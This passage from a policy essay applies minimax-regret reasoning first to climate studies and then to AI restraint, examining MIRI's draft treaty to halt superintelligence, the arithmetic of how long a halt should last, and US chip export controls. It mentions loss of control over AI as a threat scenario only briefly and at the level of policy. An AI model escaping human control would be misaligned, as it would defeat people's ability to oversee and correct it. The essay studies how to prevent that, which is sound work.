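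Much of the lopsidedness comes from one of the five damage estimates. The other four assume that warming reduces output in the year it occurs. The fifth, from a 2015 paper by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, assumes that warming slows growth, so the losses accumulate. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent is 39 percent smaller after 50 years than it would have been. Futures with this kind of damage account for most of the highest regrets. Projections of growth and emissions matter too, because a policy designed for a world with low emissions does very badly if emissions turn out to be high.

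Rennels and colleagues had to adjust the growth estimate before using it over centuries. It implies that warming helps cold countries, and by the 22nd century the gains of places like Mongolia and Finland become so implausibly large that they outweigh the ruin of hot countries. They therefore capped each country's gain at 500 percent of its GDP. The cap is sensible, but without it, more warming might have looked better in the same futures.

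An expected-value planner can also arrive at a strict policy by assuming that warming does lasting damage to economic growth. In *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020) put a damage curve based on the observed relation between temperature and growth into DICE, economist William Nordhaus's widely used model. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then supported the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The damage estimate may therefore matter as much as the decision rule.

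### A puzzle about average regret

Rennels and colleagues also tried the rule that minimizes mean regret, which is less sensitive to the worst case. It selects nearly the same policy until 2050, when emissions reach zero under both rules. After that, the world waits several decades longer before removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. They conclude that the near-term result doesn't depend much on which form of regret a planner uses.

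This is odd because minimizing average regret amounts to maximizing average welfare. The equal-weight policy does that too, yet it reaches zero nearly thirty years later. The likely explanation is that Rennels and colleagues left the equal-weight policy out of the robustness analysis, so the mean-regret rule was applied only to policies designed for a single model. If the equal-weight policy had been included, it should have had the lowest mean regret, unless the calculations put different limits on it.

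So regret alone can't explain the gap of nearly thirty years for the mean. For minimax regret, the gap may be a real effect of the rule, but we don't know how large the equal-weight policy's worst regret would be. A less strict policy could conceivably win if the list of candidates were longer.

### Limits that may favor the drastic policy

Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they capture little of the uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions. Both of their cost accounts come from the 2016 version of DICE, and they differ only in the year, 2050 or 2100, when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. Costs vary within each account, but they average over that variation before computing regret. Their list of futures therefore includes twenty in which warming slows growth but none defined by unexpectedly expensive emissions cuts.

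Adding a single scenario can change which policy minimax regret recommends, so one future in which emissions cuts are very expensive might be enough to make it recommend a slower policy. Lempert and colleagues found such a future for their strict ceiling on emissions, but only because they searched for one.

Another climate study suggests that the cost of cutting emissions matters a good deal. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, compared 43 policies, including doing nothing, across six climate models and seven discount rates. (A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a planner gives less weight to later costs and benefits.) Minimax regret always selected a policy designed for a rate of 2 percent. That is near the low end of their range of 1 to 7 percent, and a low rate favors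 early action. With their middle estimate of damage, the selected policy limited warming to at most 1.1°C if cuts were cheap, and to at most 2.2°C if cuts cost a little under three times as much.

The other major limit of the study by Rennels and colleagues is that governments choose a policy at the start and follow it until 2300, whatever they learn. If they could tighten a moderate policy after bad news, they would regret starting with it less, so the study may make moderation look worse than it is. Learning would also help a strict policy, because governments could relax it after good news. Learning helps the moderate policy more only if governments can still catch up after starting slowly.

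*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) tested a limited form of learning in a version of the DICE model where warming might shut down a major Atlantic current. The planner discovered in 2075 whether the current was sensitive to warming. A planner who cared only about the worst 1 percent of outcomes kept cutting emissions hard whatever the discovery, and one who maximized expected utility also hardly reacted. Only a planner between these extremes changed course noticeably. Without any learning, the planner focused on the worst outcomes cut emissions by just over 20 percent in 2015, compared with 15 percent for the expected-utility planner, and gradually increased the cuts to about 80 percent in 2100, twice the expected-utility planner's 40 percent.

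Although some of their omissions favor strict policy, Rennels and colleagues also left out most climate tipping points, and including these might well strengthen the case for fast cuts.

### When learning comes too late

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a simpler problem in which people do learn. A town beside a clear lake wants economic development, which brings pollution. Above some unknown level of pollution, the lake suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps for good. Lempert and Collins compared three ideas of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably well in many futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

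*Lab 4* (2025), from the university course ENGS 199.20, has students rebuild the model. The town's scientists think the threshold is probably near 0.8, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. A town that trusts them starts with pollution of 0.31 a year, while a cautious town starts at 0.01 and adds at most 0.01 each year. If the threshold is 0.9, the cautious town gives up about half the benefits of development, a regret of 8. If it is 0.3, the town that trusted the scientists has a regret of 293. Judging by these two cases alone, the town should trust the scientists only if it is more than 97 percent confident in their assessment.

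The instructor could not fully reproduce the original results and guessed the cautious strategy from a chart, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The regret is lopsided because, even though the town updates its estimate of the threshold every year, in the bad case it cuts pollution sharply only after the lake has turned cloudy. The cautious strategy starts strict and loosens gradually, which is the reverse of starting moderately and tightening later.

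Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action*, also found that early choices matter most. In their version of DICE, how fast the world increases its emissions cuts affects long-term warming more than uncertainties about the climate and the economy do. The model covered 5.2 million scenarios, according to *Achieving Tolerable Climate*, Future Hindsight's notes to an interview with Lamontagne. To have at least a 50 percent chance of a tolerable climate and economy, the world would have to reach net zero by 2030.

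That is much stricter than 2050, but the two dates are answers to different questions. Truthdig's *New Study Calls for ‘Immediate Action’ on Climate Crisis* reports that "tolerable" meant stopping warming at 2°C or less by 2100. A slower policy that misses this limit fails, however much money it saves. Lamontagne and colleagues themselves expect aggressive early cuts to be "very costly" and to do little about near-term warming.

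### A robustness study that favored a moderate policy

David Anthoff, one of Rennels's co-authors, had earlier reached a more moderate conclusion with the economist Richard Tol. In *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk* (2010), they tested carbon taxes from $0 to $500 per ton of carbon in 10,000 runs of the FUND model. The largest regret in a sample depends partly on the number of runs, so they minimized high percentiles of regret instead. The best tax was between $100 and $170, depending on the percentile, compared with $120 for maximizing expected welfare. These taxes are fairly modest, at about $27 to $46 per ton of carbon dioxide.

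Regret was lopsided here too. Anthoff and Tol note that a tax that is too strict does less harm than one that is too lenient. But a very high tax slowed economic growth so much that it made terrible outcomes more likely. They write that there is "dangerous climate change as well as dangerous climate policy". The model's nearly 900 parameters were all uncertain, and each run counted as a separate future, so the calculation didn't average away the futures in which cuts are very expensive. This probably explains part of the difference from the newer study, although the damage estimates also differ. Their tax still starts immediately and rises over time.

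### What would have to be true of AI

The climate result could carry over to AI, but above all this requires that the losses from acting be bounded and well understood. Suppose planners must choose between restraining AI and carrying on. Let *C* be the largest regret from restraint in any future they consider, and *D* the largest regret from carrying on. Minimax regret favors restraint if *C* < *D*. The planners don't need to know exactly how bad a disaster would be if they can put a ceiling on *C* and show that *D* exceeds it. Without that ceiling, even a very confident claim about the danger won't settle the choice.

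Climate economists can estimate the cost of replacing power stations, although they disagree about it. The harms of restraining AI are harder to estimate because they include any conflict over enforcement and the lost benefits of systems that nobody has built, which could be modest or enormous. The losses from a short or narrow restriction are easier to limit than those from a permanent, general one, since most of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost.

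Restraint on AI must also work in the futures where it is needed. The climate studies assume a single path of global cuts, which leaves out countries that cheat. Partial cuts would still help, because in climate models every ton not emitted reduces warming a little. But if one uncontrolled AI developer is enough to cause a disaster, restraining most of the others might achieve much less than cutting most emissions would.

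The case for acting drastically now is stronger if warnings would come too late, as they do for the town by the lake. If weaker AI systems reliably revealed the danger while governments could still respond, starting with moderate action would cause less regret.

Finally, the planners' list must include futures that could overturn the result. DeCanio and colleagues assume that one of their six climate models is correct. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes allowing for an unspecified possibility in case all the existing models are wrong. That seems even more necessary for AI, because climate researchers can at least compare their models with measured temperatures, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Planners who recommend restraint should therefore search for the futures in which it does worst, including some where it costs ten times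 what they expect, and check whether they would still recommend it.

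## A binding international halt judged across scenarios

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has written the full text of a treaty to halt frontier AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. The draft is specific enough for us to examine how such a halt would do in the futures where it does worst.

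### What the draft treaty bans and allows

The treaty measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. New runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. This is a low ceiling, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train smaller models freely. (A run of 10²² takes about a week on 16 H100s, a type of AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

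People could keep using the models they already have, but further training of those models could not exceed 10²³ operations. The coalition's technical body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the main ceiling.

A ceiling on training would not limit AI capabilities for long by itself, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds a year. The treaty therefore also restricts research on more powerful general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it might be feasible here because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

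To detect cheating, member countries would track AI chips, interview researchers, share intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also demand to inspect a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services.

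Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The target could be a country that never signed, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews these "Protective Actions", but the draft doesn't require a member to get permission first.

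The treaty has no end date, and amendments need the consensus of the council. A country can leave with twelve months' notice, but it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still attack its AI projects afterwards. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open, but suggest waiting for years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a scientific consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

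### Four trajectories and one verdict

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three other courses that AI development could take. Under Light-Touch, private companies carry on with little government intervention. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and tries to gain control over its development worldwide. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to attack each other's projects. In Off Switch and Halt, governments build the means to stop AI development and later use them. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows:

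| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

The halt dominates every other row, since none has a lower risk in any column. But the columns are kinds of harm, not scenarios, so this doesn't show that a halt does best in every scenario. Barnett and Scher treat loss of control, probably ending in extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they have no column for a world where AI is easy to control. They mention slower benefits as a drawback of halting, but this doesn't affect the ratings. They also say a halt would be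 difficult to implement, yet the low rating for war makes sense only if most countries accept it.

The verdict depends at least as much on leaving out the benefits of AI and the possibility that the agreement fails as on a high estimate of extinction risk. Even if we delete the loss-of-control column, the halt still dominates the other three options. A proper robustness analysis would have to include both the benefits and the possibility of failure.

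Scher and colleagues also argue for a halt without relying on a high estimate of extinction risk. They say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for instance in the nuclear industry. This is satisficing with a fixed threshold, and it supports a halt only if the halt itself meets the threshold. If cheating or a nuclear war left a 10 percent risk of extinction under the treaty, the threshold would rule out the treaty along with every other option.

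### If AI is easy to control

The best alternative here is to keep developing AI under fairly light rules, so the regret from a halt comes from delayed benefits. About 60 million people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. The treaty's exemptions for medical AI would recover some of this benefit. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, suspects that narrow systems will recover less of it than advocates hope.

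Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the most weight on these losses. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because everyone alive today will otherwise die and superintelligence might let them live far longer. For example, if superintelligence would make lives more than 34 times as long, a 3 percent chance of surviving its arrival gives a higher life expectancy than never building it. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

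The argument takes a "person-affecting" view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, future people who are never born because of an extinction lose nothing. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the impersonal view, which would aim to minimize existential risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he adds that the person-affecting view isn't the one he would endorse all things considered, though it might be one component of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly in favor of rushing and finds that position abhorrent. Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when their existence is at stake.

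The disagreement about whose interests count makes a large difference to how long a halt should last. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if somebody builds it now, and *d* the chance of dying from something else during a year's wait. If the wait lowers *p* by Δ, it improves the odds of reaching a safe superintelligence alive when

Δ > *d*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

Carlsmith uses a *d* of 0.75 percent for individuals and 0.1 percent for humanity, which is roughly a 10 percent chance per century of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks is easy to achieve for at least a few years. If *p* is 20 percent, the formula gives a threshold of 0.6 points for individuals and 0.08 for humanity. Bostrom assumes that people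 have 40 years left on average and puts their yearly risk of death at 2.5 percent, which raises the threshold for individuals to about 2 points.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* starts at 20 percent and halves with every five years of research. The best length of a halt is then:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | about 2 years |
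| Existing people, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | about 10 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | about 24 years |

Bostrom's models include much more, such as quality of life and how people discount the future. But the table gives some idea of how two people could agree completely about the danger of AI and the speed of alignment research and still disagree by decades about a halt.

If AI is easy to control, *p* might start at only 1 percent. Existing people then gain nothing by waiting at either rate, and humanity as a whole gains from a halt of only about two and a half years. A halt of several decades is a mistake on all of these views. Carlsmith similarly criticizes advocates who would halt AI over a 1 percent risk without asking how fast that risk is falling.

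### If AI is hard to control

The treaty was written for this scenario. Carrying on or racing would probably end in disaster, so the halt easily beats both. Its main competitor is a partial halt, in which developers can take the next step once they have shown it is safe. Carlsmith prefers the partial halt, partly because he wants researchers to use the time to study real AI systems and to get AI to do much of the alignment research. Human researchers are scarce and slow, and if they have to do all the work, *p* might fall too slowly for even a long halt to help much.

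Scher and colleagues think that relying on AI to solve alignment would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be good enough to solve it and any that are may be too dangerous to use. That could well be right, but it leaves open how else to solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest enhancing human intelligence and letting the enhanced people work on it. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, even with AI helping on the biology. The regret in this scenario therefore comes from a halt that collapses with alignment still unsolved.

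Researchers also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would wait to pause until developers are close to building dangerous systems, when researchers would presumably learn the most from a pause. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained such a system, because afterwards governments would have to police how people run it, which is much more intrusive than policing training. In August 2025 they thought that running existing models probably wouldn't speed up the creation of superintelligence much, because the models were too weak. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, so a halt that started today might already need to include controls on how people run models.

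### If a major power cheats or stays out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it would last perhaps a couple of years. Carlsmith calculates how quickly a hidden project could catch up through better algorithms alone if the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months. A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This progress might slow during a halt because fewer people would be working on it, or speed up because AI would be doing the work.

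Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building anything potentially world-ending, but that a halt of several decades would be much harder to sustain. Algorithms are difficult to monitor, and the Soviet Union set a discouraging precedent by running a huge biological weapons program for years after joining the treaty that banned it.

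If the rival is certain to race, the best alternative for a country that cares about safety is probably to keep developing AI while using as much of its lead as it can for precautions. But the rival's choice may depend on what it expects. In an example of Carlsmith's, two countries each expect a 50 percent chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first, and 60 percent if the other does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush as well, since it trusts its own system more and would rather lead the world that survives. If the rival holds back, though, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable once each side expects them, but Tan's model leaves out mutual restraint as a stable outcome.

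The stability of the restraint also depends on how much each country would mind a world led by the other. For example, a country might value extinction at 0, a rival-led world at 50, a shared world at 75, and a world it leads at 100. If a country that rushes always gets there first, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Holding back is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 if the rival does the same, and 0.4 × 50 = 20 if it doesn't. The country should hold back if it thinks its rival has less than about a 37 percent chance of rushing.

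Minimax regret ignores that chance. The largest regret is 30 for holding back and 17.5 for rushing, so the rule recommends rushing. It recommends holding back only if the country values a rival-led world at more than about 65, with a shared world still valued halfway between a rival-led world and one the country leads. A country that dreads a rival's victory enough can therefore accept all of Carlsmith's extinction figures and still find that a halt fails this test.

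Good inspections lower the chance that the other side is secretly rushing, but they can't help with a government that doesn't believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that such a government may race no matter what the other side does, and may not want an agreement in which everyone slows down.

### If enforcement leads to war

In this scenario, an agreement that relied on sanctions would have been better, even if it let some dangerous projects continue. The regret comes from the war, and perhaps also from the AI race it sets off.

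Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high for Threat of Sabotage and low for a halt, but the halt treaty keeps the same threat in reserve. The difference is that its members have agreed in advance which projects they may attack and have promised not to retaliate. That promise could help in a minor dispute, but it seems much less reliable if American missiles have just hit a data center near Shanghai, or Chinese missiles have hit one in the United States.

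The precedents Scher and colleagues give don't settle this worry. They cite the Stuxnet computer worm's sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, all of which hit countries without nuclear weapons. They also mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. Nobody has enforced an arms agreement by bombing a nuclear power, and the countries most able to build superintelligence are nuclear powers.

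There may be less violent ways to enforce a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently disable the other's clusters if the agreement broke down. Carlsmith mentions building approved data centers in places that are easy to attack, which might deter cheating without an actual attack, but would also make a surprise attack more tempting.

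The acceptable war risk from a halt depends on the decision rule. In the invented payoff table, maximin stopped recommending a halt much sooner than minimax regret did as the payoff for a failed agreement fell. A planner who uses maximin should therefore be much more reluctant to include airstrikes in the treaty.

### If the regime concentrates power

A halt gives somebody the power to decide who may train or study AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would appoint the head of the technical body, set the policy and could veto any change to the limits. Governments would also monitor where former AI researchers work. Carlsmith thinks seriously trying to rule out secret research everywhere would require far more frightening surveillance than tracking chips would. He worries most about versions of restraint that put all advanced AI into one project or depend on one country's military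 supremacy. A halt could also make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian countries, and Carlsmith thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reason not to treat carrying on as the safe option. But the two dangers arise in different scenarios. The company would gain this power only if someone built a superintelligence and controlled it, while governments could abuse the inspection system even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

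The best alternative, where available, is a regulator that approves or rejects AI systems without building any. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies planes but doesn't make them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such regulators within a country, but he sees no neutral party to do the job between rival countries. A developer might have to reveal its methods to prove that its next system is safe, and the United States would assume that anything it told an international inspector would soon reach Beijing.

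### If the halt outlasts its reasons

If researchers solve alignment in eight years, the best alternative would be to resume development in stages, but the treaty would continue until the council agreed to change it. One of the two powers could refuse, perhaps because it is behind in AI and wants the other to remain halted. A country that disagrees can't easily resume alone either, because leaving the treaty means giving up the chips. Meanwhile, at Carlsmith's rate, each extra decade adds about one percentage point of existential risk from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

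People may also demand more certainty than anyone can provide. Carlsmith warns against requiring a formal proof or near-total consensus that further development is safe, since waiting for either has its own dangers.

Ending the halt suddenly could be nearly as bad as never ending it. The treaty lets factories keep producing chips, so developers would have a large stock available as soon as the limits ended. A forum commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against pausing, describes how progress might then partly catch up with its old trend. Powerful AI would arrive later than without a pause, but people would have less time to deal with the most dangerous stage.

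An expiry date would prevent a halt from continuing by default, but it would also let either power end the halt by refusing to renew it. If AI is hard to control, that could be a fatal flaw. Limits that loosen gradually as developers pass agreed safety tests seem better than a permanent ban or a fixed expiry date, although they need a trusted evaluator, which Carlsmith doubts rivals can set up.

### Where the politics stands

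Public support for a halt has grown since MIRI began drafting. In their 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to a November 2026 Reason article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. Without matching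 restrictions abroad, either law would face the six-month problem.

After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. That same month, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* that Trump had told foreign leaders he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

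Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office described the compact as covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, but did not list a ceiling on training.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, from early declarations and transparency to the safe creation of superintelligence. The treaty comes in the fourth. Joint statements and an incident channel belong roughly to the first two. The third stage, in which the two powers negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, has not visibly begun.

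The prospects for a halt could change quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, according to the forum summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He argues that people now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but closer to superintelligence they could see it in what existing systems do. His argument assumes fairly gradual progress. If AI improves itself very rapidly near the end, governments may have little time to observe those systems.

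### When a halt is robust and when it is a bet

A halt comes closest to being a robust drastic move if it includes both the United States and China, each can verify what the other is doing, and they have a realistic way to end it. During a five-year halt, on Carlsmith's figures, humanity would face about half a percentage point of existential risk from other causes, and about 300 million people would die, some of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. If AI is easy to control, this is an enormous sacrifice, though a roughly bounded one. If AI is hard to control, the same five years could remove far more than half a point of risk. A planner who gives weight to future generations could therefore accept this trade without thinking that extinction is likely.

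Someone who counts only existing people may still reject a halt, especially at Bostrom's rate. Whether a halt is robust depends on one's view of whose losses matter, and testing it in more scenarios won't settle that question.

A halt becomes a big bet when one country attempts it alone, when enforcing it might mean attacking a nuclear power, or when two governments could keep it going indefinitely for their own purposes. Each case includes a scenario in which halting leads to a disaster that a milder policy might have avoided. MIRI's draft avoids the first problem but not the other two. The bet could still be good, and it probably is for anyone who agrees with MIRI that extinction is the default outcome. But that argument assumes a high probability of catastrophe, which many governments don't accept.

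The draft would be less risky if it included inspections that the inspected country couldn't veto, used shut-off switches instead of airstrikes between the great powers, and loosened its limits as developers passed agreed tests. These changes would probably also make it harder to negotiate, since each would require the two powers to give up some control. As of the end of 2026, neither government has offered even the unamended draft.

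## Compute controls judged across scenarios

No government has agreed to halt AI, but the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions are one form of compute control, a rule on who may make, buy or use the chips on which companies train and run frontier AI. Compute controls range in severity from requiring companies to file a form to requiring them to keep every large cluster of chips in a building that inspectors can enter. The measures differ greatly in what they cost and in how much a government can later reverse, though people often argue about "compute governance" as if it were a single policy.

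### From reporting to monitored sites

A reporting rule makes developers tell the government about training runs above a set size. If AI turns out to be benign, the rule will have taken some staff time and created a small risk that commercial secrets leak. A government can also repeal it quickly, leaving little behind except what officials learned from the reports. For example, a 2023 executive order by President Biden required reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in 2025.

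Chip tracking means keeping a register of who owns each advanced chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to register because only a few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the halt treaty, would look for chips already sold by combining supply-chain records, intelligence, power-use data and tips from whistleblowers. If AI is benign, owners will have put up with paperwork and lost some privacy for little benefit. A government can close the register at any time, but it can't easily remove tracking hardware from chips in use. Foreign buyers who distrust that hardware may also have already switched to another supplier.

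Export controls deny chips to certain buyers. They cost the seller's country revenue, and if AI is benign, they also needlessly hold back useful AI in the buyer's country. Officials can lift them as quickly as they can drop a reporting rule, but they can't undo the rival's response, which may be to build its own chip industry.

A cap on training forbids runs above a set size. In a benign world the loss is large, because everyone has to wait for the benefits of larger models. A legislature could lift a cap in a day. But while a cap is in force, it gives developers a reason to find ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation, and they will still know those methods after it is lifted.

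The most drastic measure is to concentrate chips in monitored sites. Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s together outside such a site. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, to check whether a company was training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace much of this inspection. If AI is benign, companies will have moved expensive equipment and given up much of their secrecy unnecessarily. They could move the chips back, but the government would still have an inspectorate and would know where most of the country's computing power had gone. A few large sites are also easier to seize or bomb than thousands of small ones.

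### What US export controls have changed

The current American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), wrote that it wants to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license, unless the buyer is an American company.

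"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. By the treaty draft's figures, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the largest the treaty would allow anyone, in about two weeks. The rule therefore makes it hard for Chinese companies to rent enough chips abroad to train frontier models, but it still lets them rent enough for a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

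Companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that AIAIAI.FYI relays in *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The real loss is probably smaller, since some of these deals may get licenses and, with chips in short supply, other customers will want the capacity.

Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have arrived there, which is around a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data that suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. By comparison, Nvidia legally sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

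Even so, Chinese developers still seem to be short of chips. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. This suggests that Huawei can't yet match the largest American clusters, though comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

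The best evidence that export controls are not fully reversible is that chip sales to China were slow to recover after Washington relaxed them. The United States eased its policy in January 2026 and began to consider individual applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, when officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinizing the trade. China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, case by case. Each company had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.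 By then, Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market. Nvidia has since stopped its licensed shipments without explaining why.

The controls didn't cause all of this. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before 2022 and would have pursued it without them, though perhaps more slowly. But the episode shows that withdrawing a control doesn't restore the old market.

The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, was soon abandoned. The Biden administration issued this worldwide licensing system in January 2025, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in the November 2026 rule. A government can apparently abandon a control with few lasting effects if it acts before other countries have had time to adapt.

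### Whether frontier AI still needs scarce chips

All five measures work better if developers need large numbers of chips that few companies can make. Frontier developers still seem to need them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. Some of that pays for running models rather than training them, but a company that could get the same results with a few hundred chips would hardly spend so much. Stewart also cites Epoch research finding that disruptions to the chip supply chain would hurt China more than the United States.

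This could change if Chinese factories catch up, or if someone learns to train advanced AI on ordinary computers. A reporting rule would then cover fewer of the training runs that matter, but the loss would be small. The loss from export controls would be much larger, because the United States would have lost both its lead in chips and the business it gave up to protect that lead.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

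A training cap counts operations, but the danger comes from what a model can do. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* operations allows what would take

*C* × *g*ᵗ

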